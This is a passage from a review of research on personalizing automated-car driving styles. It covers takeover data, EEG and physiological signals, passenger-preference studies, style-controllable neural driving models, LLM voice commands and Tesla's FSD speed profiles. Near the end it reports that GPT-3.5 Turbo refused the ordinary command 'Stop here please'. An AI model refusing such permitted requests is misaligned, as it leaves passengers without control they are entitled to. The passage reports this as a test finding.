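| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed speed setting | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Forty of the 43 participants rated the learning system's speeds higher. For general satisfaction, 34 rated it higher, six rated it lower and three gave the same score. Several of those who rated it lower still preferred its speeds but disliked that it gave no explanation, for example when its speed differed from the one on the display.

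This is better evidence of a good ride than the similarity scores common in IRL research, because people experienced the result and rated it. But everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also told participants that the systems would adapt to them in some way, which may have made the ordinary one disappointing. Much of the drop in speed-setting changes may have occurred only because the learning system saved these settings between drives and the ordinary system did not.

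The study lasted an hour per person, too short to show whether drivers eventually stop intervening. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and affected drivers found it hard to undo what it had learned. The researchers propose that the system learn only from corrections a driver makes consistently over several drives. Another risk is that the learning system, unlike the ordinary one, can exceed the speed limit if the driver has done so before.

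### What a takeover reveals

A takeover shows that the driver wanted something other than what the car was doing, but the reason is often unclear. If a car accelerates hard to merge and the driver brakes, the driver may dislike that acceleration, may have seen a truck that the car missed, or may not want to join that road.

Records from real cars suggest that many takeovers have little to do with style. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected records of takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Of these takeovers, 35.8 percent involved navigation, such as a car failing to make a planned right turn. Lane changes accounted for 33.5 percent and avoiding obstacles for 22.3 percent. A takeover during a lane change could reflect either a preference or a mistake by the car.

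A takeover can serve as a comparison in which the driver preferred the correction to the car's plan. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains a driving model to imitate expert corrections, then trains it on preferences derived from them. This comparison is less certain than one between two finished drives, because the takeover interrupts the car's plan before anyone sees how it would have turned out. The correction may also be too late or unnecessary.

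Ren and colleagues made the weaker assumption that, from any moment shortly before a takeover, the next six seconds of recorded driving were probably not ideal. They generated alternatives by varying the car's plans and moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A neural network trained on the recordings scored the alternatives, and the best one replaced the recorded driving as a training example only if it scored clearly higher.

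The study used 11,162 takeovers for training and tested the resulting models on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model completed 70.9 percent of the scenes successfully. Training it to copy the recorded driving raised this to 75.3 percent, and the study's method raised it to 81.6 percent. The copy training made the model slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles with oncoming traffic. In a related test, success fell from 81 to 76 percent when the scoring network learned from pairs that treated the driver's correction as the better option.

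Success in these tests mostly meant avoiding collisions with other road users, obstacles and curbs. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The results therefore show that late corrections make poor training examples, but they do not show whether passengers preferred the new driving.

The purpose of the training also determines which takeovers are useful. *DRARL* (2025) looks for surrounding road users whose movements could explain each takeover. If it finds none, it labels the takeover "casual" and discards it. This makes sense for a system that learns to handle hazards, but many casual takeovers may be the voluntary adjustments that the Porsche system learns from. A car that learns both safety and style from takeovers would first have to separate the two kinds.

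The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. Some methods treat it as approval, but the driver may be tolerating a mildly unpleasant ride or not paying attention.

### Signals from the body

Sensors that measure a passenger's reactions could provide feedback without any questions or pedal presses. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They analyzed data from 20 people driving in virtual reality, focusing on a brain response that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event, such as the car ahead braking suddenly. They trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether the response would be strong, and its predictions were 82 percent accurate. They then trained a simulated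 car, penalizing it for situations likely to cause a strong response.

For comparison, they trained another car on 2,000 choices between pairs of two-second clips, which took three people about ten hours to make. On a 100-point score for completing routes without collisions, the EEG-trained car averaged 79 in an emergency-braking test and the comparison-trained car 66. In a left-turn test, the averages were 57 and 49. Results varied widely between training runs, particularly in the braking test, so the ranking is uncertain.

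The score also did not measure comfort, and a strong brain response indicates surprise or effort, not dislike. The response was much weaker when the car braked by itself and the participants only had to steer. Passengers in an automated car are closer to that situation, so their signals may be harder to use.

Field studies in a real automated car gave similar results. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) reports only minor correlations between the car's data and readings from a simple EEG headband, and the researchers stopped using EEG to infer feelings. Breathing was more informative, because different participants tended to breathe fastest at similar places along the route, but the researchers still needed voice recordings to help interpret it.

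Facial expressions and heart rate also have limits as signals of how safe people feel. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) gives its main result in its title. It also reviews earlier research on heart rate, which needs a longer observation period than skin conductance and so is less suited to detecting brief moments of fear. In one of the reviewed studies, heart rate rose during risky events, but the researchers found no measurable relation to how much risk people felt.

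In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a car can reliably measure its passenger's emotions and show that learning can still be difficult. Their software treats the trip with the higher average emotion score as the preferred one, then applies the choice model and query rule described above. They tested it on three simulated passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. After 256 trips of up to a minute each, the average emotion score had improved in seven of the nine cases.

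The learned weights did not always reflect what the simulated passengers cared about. One passenger's emotion score fell by four points for each point of motion sickness, but when susceptibility to sickness was high, the software gave sickness only 3 percent of the total weight and acceleration 42 percent. Acceleration also contributes to sickness, so different weights could explain the same choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

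Another passenger liked speed, but the emotion score dropped sharply once sickness reached a threshold. When this passenger was highly susceptible to motion sickness, sickness under the learned driving stayed below the threshold in three of four test trips and exceeded it for nearly eight seconds in the fourth. That trip reduced the average emotion score from 0.75 to −33. A fixed limit on predicted sickness would match this passenger's preference better, but the software could only adjust weights.

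## Whether passengers want a car that drives like them

Studies disagree on whether people want a car that copies their own driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* cites two studies in which people preferred a familiar style and two in which they preferred a more defensive one, meaning slower, gentler driving with larger gaps. Cautious drivers generally want a cautious car, so the disagreement is mostly about what faster drivers want as passengers.

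### A blind comparison

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, let people ride with a copy of their own driving without telling them it was theirs. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen that gave no sense of motion. On a later day, they rode as passengers through four parts of the route, two on an expressway and two in a city. They rode each part in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

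In a pilot study, some people recognized their own driving by its clumsy braking, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the recorded paths. They also gave each style a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one part of the route. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test treated about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them. The difference was significant in only two parts: a lane change with a fast car approaching from behind and a left turn at a traffic light. In the other expressway part, several participants had left more room than the defensive car did, and participants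 on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

In each part, between 46 and 67 percent of participants also failed to identify their own driving style, yet 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to it. One participant, riding with a copy of their own driving, said it left more room than they probably would have. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But participants were asked about preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have liked a ride first and then assumed it resembled their own driving.

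### The evidence for a familiar style

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, used a questionnaire to classify 32 drivers as aggressive or defensive, with 16 in each group. Each person rode in either an aggressive or a defensive automated car on a desktop simulator, through 12 city scenarios that included a pedestrian running into the road. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the defensive car averaged 45. Participants could take over at any time by pressing a button.

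| Driver | Car | Comfort (0 to 8) | Preference (0 to 8) | Safety (0 to 8) | Takeovers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 6.50 | 6.38 | 5.88 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive | Defensive | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.88 | 2.75 |
| Defensive | Aggressive | 4.00 | 4.13 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Defensive | Defensive | 6.63 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

Ma and Zhang conclude that a car should match its driver's style. Their results clearly support this only for defensive drivers, who felt significantly safer and more comfortable in the defensive car. Aggressive drivers tended to prefer the aggressive car, but the difference was not significant, and each group had only eight people. Two people made 12 of the 22 takeovers by aggressive drivers in the defensive car. On these figures, giving everyone the defensive car would lower aggressive drivers' comfort by 0.75 points compared with a matched car, while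 giving everyone the aggressive car would lower defensive drivers' comfort by 2.63 points.

The other study on this side, *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), examined overtaking in a simulator. According to *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?*, a set of slides by Käthner (2017) from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), participants overtook 25 times in each of three situations and returned three months later. Thirty-five of them then compared their own style with four typical styles that the researchers had extracted from the recordings. The slides' summary reports that many but not all participants liked their own style, and not in every situation. The great majority also preferred certain typical styles, so a few well-chosen presets might satisfy most people without copying each person's driving.

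### Moving simulators and real roads

*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) used a moving simulator, which let 24 participants feel braking and cornering along five miles of English country and village roads. They compared recordings of one defensive and one aggressive human driver with the driving of a neural network trained on ten people's driving. They rated comfort on one day and naturalness on another, where "natural" meant closest to their own driving.

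The odds of a high comfort rating were four times as high for the defensive recording as for the aggressive one. The 11 participants who scored highest on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found both recordings about equally natural but still found the defensive one more comfortable. For them, a ride could resemble their own driving without being the most comfortable.

Participants can also set the style themselves instead of choosing among recordings. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a simulated highway in a moving simulator, then adjusted an automated car on a touchscreen until it felt comfortable and acceptable. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the manual ones, kept longer headways and stayed closer to the center of the lane. Some of this may reflect the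 software more than the participants' wishes. For example, the touchscreen had settings for speed, acceleration, overtaking and following distance, but apparently none for lane position, so the better centering does not reveal a preference.

The evidence from real roads is more mixed. *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* describes an experiment by Yusof and colleagues in which assertive and defensive drivers experienced three driving styles with different accelerations in an equipped car. Overall, they preferred the defensive style, and this is one of two studies that support that side of the dispute.

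*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a motorway near Stuttgart. The participants first drove the 71-kilometer route themselves, then rode it in the passenger seat of a car that drove defensively. The researchers presented the car as highly automated, but a safety driver was supervising ordinary assistance systems, which drove without intervention about three-quarters of the time. The participants rated situations along the way on a scale from −3 to 3.

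The 23 people whose own driving resembled the car's gave it an average comfort score of 2.26, and the 19 who drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. Safety ratings showed no such relation. This is only weak evidence that passengers prefer a familiar style, because everyone rode in the same defensive style. The study compares different people's opinions of one car and does not show that the more aggressive drivers would have preferred a car that drove like them. When asked afterward which style they would want, 26 of the 42 chose the car's, alone or along with others. Many of the complaints were about decisions such as which lane to use, and a car could make those decisions differently without accelerating or braking harder.

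For robotaxi riders, the alternative is usually a hired driver rather than driving themselves. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders valued the cars' constant attention and consistent, unemotional driving. These are reasons to prefer a robotaxi to an unpredictable stranger, but they don't show whether riders would also like a car that drives like them.

### Why being driven feels different

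Unlike drivers, passengers often don't know the car is about to brake until it slows, and they can't correct a gap that feels too small. In an online survey reported in *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun*, people most often attributed their discomfort as passengers to close following and fast driving. Vasile's participants seemed aware that driving can feel different to a passenger. On a five-point scale from calm to sporty, they rated their own driving at 2.62 but thought a passenger would rate it at 2.90. If the same maneuver feels sportier to a passenger, an automated car has to drive more gently than its owner does for the ride to feel the same to the owner.

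Motion sickness is another reason to want a gentler ride. It affects passengers more than drivers, who can anticipate the movements they cause, and it tends to get worse when people read or look at a screen. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) compares two people driving the same car over the same section of road. The one who took 300 seconds made sharper movements, especially sideways, than the one who took 400. A passenger might choose the faster ride when watching the road but accept the extra 100 seconds when answering email.

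Most of these experiments would miss that change. Ma and Zhang told participants to monitor the road, and Vasile's participants had to watch the traffic to rate the car's decisions. Simulators without motion also can't reproduce the forces that make people carsick on a winding road. The studies may therefore underestimate how gently people want to be driven when they are doing something else.

Lack of trust can produce a similar preference for caution. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) describes a study in which 103 people read about drives on different roads, in different weather and traffic. For each drive, they stated how fast they would go and how fast they would want an automated car to go, assuming nobody would be fined for speeding. They wanted the car to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would. According to a line fitted to the answers,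 the gap shrank from nearly 8 km/h at the lowest level of trust in automated cars to practically zero at the highest, though trust explained only about 15 percent of the variation.

Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey of 352 people. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars* reports, but those who trusted the technology wanted the car to drive as they do.

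So people may want a more familiar style as they get used to automated cars. But neither survey followed anyone over time, and trust does not always keep growing. Among Vasile's participants, trust rose from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale after a single ride, whether or not the car drove like them. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, by Qu, Zhou and colleagues, also found an increase during short simulator sessions, but trust had dropped four months later.

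Older people can prefer a driving style unlike their own. Peng and colleagues cite research in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favored a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Delmas and colleagues attribute this to the effect of age on driving. Someone who drives more slowly because their eyesight or reactions have worsened may still want an automated car to drive faster than they do.

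### Measuring comfort

Engineers often express comfort as limits on acceleration and jerk, like those Rothenhäusler and colleagues imposed on their simulated cars. One such limit comes from how drivers respond to yellow lights. In a model that Delmas and colleagues describe, drivers tend to keep going if stopping would require braking harder than 3 to 3.5 meters per second squared.

Staying below a limit does not guarantee a comfortable ride. At ordinary intersections, Ma and Zhang's aggressive car braked at about 2.2 meters per second squared and the defensive one at 1.1, both well under that figure. Defensive drivers still found the aggressive car much less comfortable. The simulator did not move, so they can't have felt the braking. Their discomfort must have come from what they saw, which included higher speeds, smaller gaps and much harder braking in the hazard scenes. Limits on acceleration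 and jerk do not restrict speed or the size of gaps.

Questionnaires cover physical discomfort and worry, but the answers depend on when and how researchers ask. A rating at the end of a drive merges many moments into one number. A handheld trigger lets people report discomfort as it happens, but in an earlier study that Vasile and colleagues discuss, participants either squeezed it fully or not at all. Vasile's team collected spoken ratings instead, and found in a trial run that people sometimes needed up to a minute to decide on one. More than half of the 2,544 situations then received the highest comfort score, which made it hard to tell good rides from better ones.

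People may also fail to notice the differences they are rating. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) compared ways of positioning a simulated car in its lane. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic over one that copied their own driving, but only 47 percent said they clearly noticed differences between the styles.

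Heart rate and skin conductance can register stress without interrupting the passenger, within the limits described earlier. Body movement can also indicate how comfortable a passenger is. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* predicts comfort from measures of postural instability in 60 passengers in a real car.

These measures don't agree well enough to replace one another. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes automated shuttle rides in which brain recordings showed no raised stress, yet passengers said in interviews that they preferred having an operator on board. Both results could be correct, since a person can sit calmly through a ride and still want someone there in case of trouble. Researchers also share no definition of comfort that would settle which measure to trust.

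### What to use as training data

A recording of someone's driving shows how they drive, but many people drive more assertively than they want to be driven. Making each car somewhat more cautious than the person it imitates would be a reasonable first correction, but no single amount would suit everyone. The correction would be too large for people who already drive cautiously, and some older drivers want a car that is less cautious than they are. Basu's results suggest that the correction should also vary with the maneuver.

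Asking people to demonstrate the ride they want, as Gu and colleagues did in their swerving experiment, may not solve the problem. Vasile and colleagues asked participants to drive the return half of the route as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.36, which was not significantly different from the 0.38 for their normal driving. The scale covered only speed and following distance, so gentler braking or steering would not have changed the score. Even so, people may find it hard to demonstrate the driving style they want as passengers.

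Feedback from people who are being driven avoids this difficulty. Shah's participants could feel the effect of each setting before choosing one, and drivers who correct an assistance system are responding to the car's behavior instead of demonstrating their own. A recording can still provide the starting point, as in the experiment by Schrum and colleagues. People should also give feedback in the conditions in which they will use the car. Someone who approves of a style while watching the road may reject it when they start to read, and someone who wants extra caution on a first ride may find it tedious after a year.

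## Neural driving models that adapt to a user's style or instructions

Most of the methods so far adjust weights in a formula, but many newer driving models have no such formula. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs a trajectory. A network trained to imitate recordings of many people's driving tends toward an average of their styles, and it has no weight on jerk that an engineer could raise. To give it a particular style, engineers either add an input or change the network's parameters.

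### Style labels

The simplest extra input to a driving model is a style label. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labeled nearly 30,000 real driving scenarios from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. Each scenario got one label from rules about speed, acceleration and distance to others, and another from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video. The final label was aggressive if either of these was aggressive, conservative if both were conservative, and normal otherwise.

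The researchers then added the label as an input to four existing driving models. They scored the results for safety, progress and comfort, with comfort limits 20 percent looser in aggressive scenes and 20 percent tighter in conservative ones. Three of the four models improved, and the best rose from 79.3 to 84.1 out of 100. Matching the driver's style accounts for little of that gain, because this model still scored between 83.0 and 83.9 when it was given the same label in every scene.

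The labels may also be a poor measure of style. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the car was nearly stationary in 77.5 percent of a sample's "conservative" scenes. Waiting at a red light, for example, doesn't show that a driver is cautious. After accounting for the road and traffic, the labels explained less than 4 percent of the variation in how hard people accelerated, braked and jolted the car.

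### A single adjustable number

In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the labels with a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). They recorded people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and told them to vary their style. At a left turn across traffic, for example, a driver might wait for oncoming cars or go without slowing down.

Such recordings are hard to imitate because they contain different actions for the same situation, and a network that averages these actions may produce one that matches none of them. STAGE therefore uses an encoder during training, a small network that takes the situation and the driver's action as input. The encoder summarizes the action as a style value and other numbers that capture variation unrelated to aggressiveness, such as the steering that keeps a car on a roundabout. The main network learns to reproduce the action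 from this summary and the situation.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

- The imitation error is the difference between the predicted and recorded trajectory, steering and throttle.
- The ranking error is high when the more aggressive of two driving samples gets the lower style value. It uses the choice model from preference learning, but the question is which sample is more aggressive, not which is better.
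- The third error keeps the other numbers close to a bell curve centered on zero, so that zero represents typical behavior.

In use, there is no human action to summarize, so the software drops the encoder. It takes the style value from the slider and sets the other numbers to zero.

The researchers use a formula to rank the pairs, since ranking thousands by hand would be slow. A sample's aggressiveness score rises with speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 meters, the score also rises as the distance shrinks and as the car moves away from its lane line, which the researchers treat as a sign of overtaking. If two cars have the same speed, throttle and lane position, a car 8 meters from its neighbor ranks as more aggressive than one 18 meters away.

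The slider's scale of aggressiveness comes from the formula, which doesn't include the speed limit or the type of road. A car cruising on an empty highway can therefore score as more aggressive than one that forces its way through a slow intersection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same slider value can feel more or less aggressive in different scenes, so people may have to keep adjusting it. They suggest a scoring formula that accounts more for the situation.

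In the simulator, higher style values produced faster left turns and more overtaking, while lower values kept the car behind slower traffic. Across 20 random scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92 percent of the distance on average. A version without the other numbers completed 62 percent, which suggests that separating style from the rest of the variation matters. The researchers also checked whether the car reproduced the style values of human drives, but they used STAGE's own style module to measure both the car's driving and the human drives. The test therefore shows that the slider works consistently, but not whether passengers agree with its scale.

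Zheng and colleagues built a similar control without rankings. They treated six existing driving programs as six drivers and trained a small add-on for each, which makes a shared model imitate that driver. Users can scale an add-on's effect from zero to full strength or mix several. On a harshness scale where recorded human driving scores 0, the shared model scored 0.47 without add-ons. The harshest add-on gradually raised this to 3.24, and the smoothest lowered it to 0.05.

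Mixing styles gave less predictable results. A blend of 60 percent of the harshest style and 40 percent of the smoothest scored 2.66, although the weighted average of their scores would be 1.96. The control also failed to reproduce the distances that the original programs kept from other road users. All six programs left more room than the human drivers did, but all six add-ons left less. Average speed hardly varied between programs. Passengers complain most about close following and fast driving, so a control that mainly changes acceleration and jerk would miss much of what they care about. The styles also come from software and may not resemble the differences between people.

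### A style vector for each driver

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each driver with a vector of ten measurements. Unlike a single number, a vector can describe someone who drives fast but leaves large gaps. Fifty people drove four one-kilometer routes in a simulator, two routes eight times and the other two twice. The researchers calculated many measurements for each drive and kept the ten that varied most between drivers.

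Their method, Personal Driving Style Adaptation (PDSA), has three steps:

1. Train a general end-to-end driving model.
2. Train a small network to estimate the ten measurements from a trajectory and an overhead view of the scene.
3. For each driver, adjust only the last part of the driving model, which outputs the trajectory, until the estimated measurements of its plans are close to the driver's own.

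The rest of the model stays fixed, to preserve its general driving ability.

The researchers score the match by comparing two sets of drives using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A formula gives any two drives a similarity between 0 and 1. MMD² is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If the sets are indistinguishable, the result is zero. The style-match score is 1/(1 + MMD), so a perfect match scores 1. MMD is at most √2, even for sets with nothing in common, so the score can't fall below about 0.41, and a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that two styles are 68 percent alike.

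| Comparison | Style-match score |
|---|---|
| A driver with their own other drives | 0.941 |
| PDSA, in a comparison of methods | 0.7055 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.6811 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
| PDSA, in the main experiment | 0.6800 |
| Preference learning | 0.6796 |
| General model, not personalized | 0.6652 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.6591 |

Dong and colleagues report two scores for PDSA without explaining the difference. PDSA clearly beats the alternatives if the higher score is used, but does slightly worse than behavior cloning with the lower one.

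The personalized car is still far from driving like its owner, matching that person about as well as a randomly chosen other driver does. PDSA closes 5 to 15 percent of the gap between the general model's score and the score of a driver compared with themselves. The improvement was 0.006 on one route and 0.024 on the other, although most drivers' scores rose on both.

In a separate study with 50 participants, 76 percent preferred PDSA to the general model on one route and 72 percent on the other. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that their score reflects how people perceive style. But PDSA also raised a standard driving score on their own routes from 58.2 to 70.1, so people may have preferred it because it drove better, whether or not its style resembled theirs. Comparing it with a car adapted to someone else would separate the two explanations.

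### Habits and instructions

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with short-term requests such as "I'm in a rush." Thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. One network turns each person's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers, and another does the same with their recorded driving. Training makes a person's two lists similar to each other and different from other people's. The driving model then takes the questionnaire list as an input, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for driving as that person did.

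For requests, the reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. Safety is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. Efficiency is 1 at a preferred speed and falls as the car's speed gets further from it. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits and 0 otherwise. Given each request and a description of the scene, the language model GPT-5 proposed the weights, thresholds and preferred speed, within preset bounds for each style. Experts then reviewed the proposals.

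Suppose a car can drive at 12 meters per second with a time to collision of two seconds, or at 8 with four seconds, and both are comfortable. For "I'm late," the weights might be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a preferred speed of 12. For "take it easy," they might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with a threshold of three seconds and a preferred speed of 8. If efficiency falls to 0.45 when the speed is 4 meters per second off, the rewards are:

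| Request | Faster option | Slower option |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm late" | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| "Take it easy" | 0.39 | **1.00** |

The user's request changes both what counts as safe and how much safety matters. A two-second margin gets the full safety score when the user says "I'm late" and a score of zero when the user says "take it easy."

These weights are used only during training. After training, the network takes the camera image, the numbers from the questionnaire and the request, and outputs changes in speed and steering that it adds to a basic plan. The paper compares the network with SimLingo, the model it is based on, and with a version trained on fixed weights.

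| Model | Request | Average speed (m/s) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 7.66 | 65.8% |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 7.21 | 65.6% |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 71.0% |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 7.75 | 71.1% |
| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 7.72 | 67.4% |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 6.18 | 71.6% |

The fixed-weight version drove almost the same way regardless of the request, so most of the adaptation comes from changing the weights. A conservative request made the car much slower than SimLingo, but an aggressive one made it hardly any faster.

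To test whether the car matched drivers' long-term habits, Wang and colleagues sorted drivers into groups with similar driving and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did so on 92 percent of test routes for each of two drivers from the training data and on 83 percent for each of two new drivers, though matching a group is easier than matching an individual. Ten people also rated how closely the car resembled each of these drivers, and the average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

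### Spoken requests in a real car

The three systems above drove only in simulators. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, tested spoken requests in a Lexus on closed tracks and in a parking lot. Their system, Talk2Drive, transcribes the request and sends it to GPT-4 with the speed limit, the weather and the positions of nearby cars. GPT-4 writes a short program that changes the target speed and how the car follows its path. The car rejects programs that are badly formatted or would make it exceed the speed limit.

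GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds to respond, and a car at 72 km/h covers 32 meters in that time. *LLM4AD* (2024) therefore keeps the language model separate from the fast software that controls the car. A request can change the style of the next maneuver, but the language model is too slow to respond to an emergency.

Cui and colleagues compared Talk2Drive with a system that responded to keywords such as "accelerate." On the highway track, when drivers gave direct commands, they took over in 7 percent of trials with Talk2Drive and 33 percent with the keyword system. When they gave mild hints, such as saying they felt a bit motion-sick, the rates were 31 and 77 percent. Much of this improvement probably comes simply from Talk2Drive's ability to understand the request, because a keyword system can't respond to a hint that contains no keyword.

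Talk2Drive also saves each request, the resulting program and the person's comment afterward, and uses them the next time that person speaks. In the parking lot, this memory reduced takeovers for all three drivers tested, from 23 to 8 percent for one of them. The car followed a fixed path and varied only its speed, so the test covered a small part of driving style.

A later system runs on the car instead of in the cloud. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* that it reduced takeovers in a real car by up to 76.9 percent.

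### Data, safety and "hurry up"

STAGE needs no driving data from a new user, who only moves a slider. Drive My Way needs a questionnaire, but two people who give the same answers get the same long-term style, even if they drive differently. PDSA can capture those differences, but it needs recordings and separate training for each person. Dong and colleagues recorded about 66 minutes per driver in a simulator where everyone drove the same routes. Ordinary trips vary more, so a real car might need more data to separate a driver's habits from the effects of traffic.

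The safety results are hard to compare because the tests differ. Liu and colleagues report a single completion rate for STAGE rather than one for each slider setting, so the risk at the aggressive end is unknown. With PDSA, the average success rate on the researchers' own routes fell slightly, from 98.9 to 98.4 percent, but results for the most aggressive drivers may be worse than the average.

Drive My Way gives the clearest evidence that aggressive requests can worsen driving performance. It failed on 32.6 percent of routes with aggressive requests, against 28.4 percent with conservative ones. An aggressive request can also add to the effect of a driver's habits. For one driver whose profile already produced fast driving, adding an aggressive request in emergency-braking scenes lowered the driving score from 95.1 to 84.0. The scores for three other drivers, one of them almost as fast, fell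 by two points or less. Each type of scene had only three routes, so a single bad run could explain the larger drop.

Talk2Drive's speed check did not prevent close encounters in the real car, because it does not limit how closely the car may cut in front of another. When the car did not yield at an intersection, the average time to collision was 0.94 seconds, below the 1.5 seconds that Cui and colleagues use as their safety threshold. Human drivers averaged 1.14 seconds in the same situation.

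Only the language systems have to interpret commands such as "hurry up," and they can misinterpret them. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's software with four language models and 30 spoken commands. On the highway, "Please speed up" produced a lane change to the left with all four. The software's own keyword rule produced the same lane change, so the cause may be the instructions given to all the models rather than their understanding of English. One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused the command "Stop here please." Another, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took more than 100 seconds to respond. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but Feakins and colleagues also found errors in the speech transcription, which a better language model can't always correct.

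A spoken request is still ambiguous when the car transcribes it correctly. A passenger who says "hurry up" wants less delay, but may not accept harder braking or smaller gaps to get it. Drive My Way treats urgency as a request for an aggressive style, which can change delay, braking and gaps together. STAGE's slider has the same problem, because one number controls speed, gaps and overtaking. A car could instead let the request change the weights on delay and comfort while keeping the time-to-collision threshold fixed. Menner and colleagues similarly keep safety constraints out of what their planner learns.

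## Driving profiles that customers can choose

The simplest way to personalize how a car drives is for the manufacturer to program a few driving styles and let the customer pick one. The best-known menu of styles is in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads. A human driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

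### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's FSD has five "speed profiles," from the cautious Sloth to the aggressive Mad Max. The profile determines how fast the car drives and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Tesla added Sloth and Mad Max in the same software release in October 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*. The company promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" in Mad Max than in its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that an earlier Mad Max mode appeared in beta testing in 2018 and that Tesla removed it after a public outcry. SlashGear's *Tesla's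 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a car using the new version to drive at 84 mph in a 65 mph zone. The industry watcher who posted it said the mode would not go above 85 mph.

In early versions of FSD, owners could also set a maximum speed. Tesla removed that setting with version 14 in 2025, so owners now choose speed and style together. Many would prefer to use the profile for style and set the speed themselves, much as ordinary adaptive cruise control has separate settings for speed and gap. An owner who likes frequent overtaking but wants to stay within the speed limit may find no FSD profile that does both.

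The profiles also change from one software update to the next. IT之家 reports that some owners found Standard too fast, while others said Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called the maximum-speed setting an "anti-pattern" and indicated that Tesla had no plans to restore it. He said the company was instead working to make FSD fit each driver's preferences.

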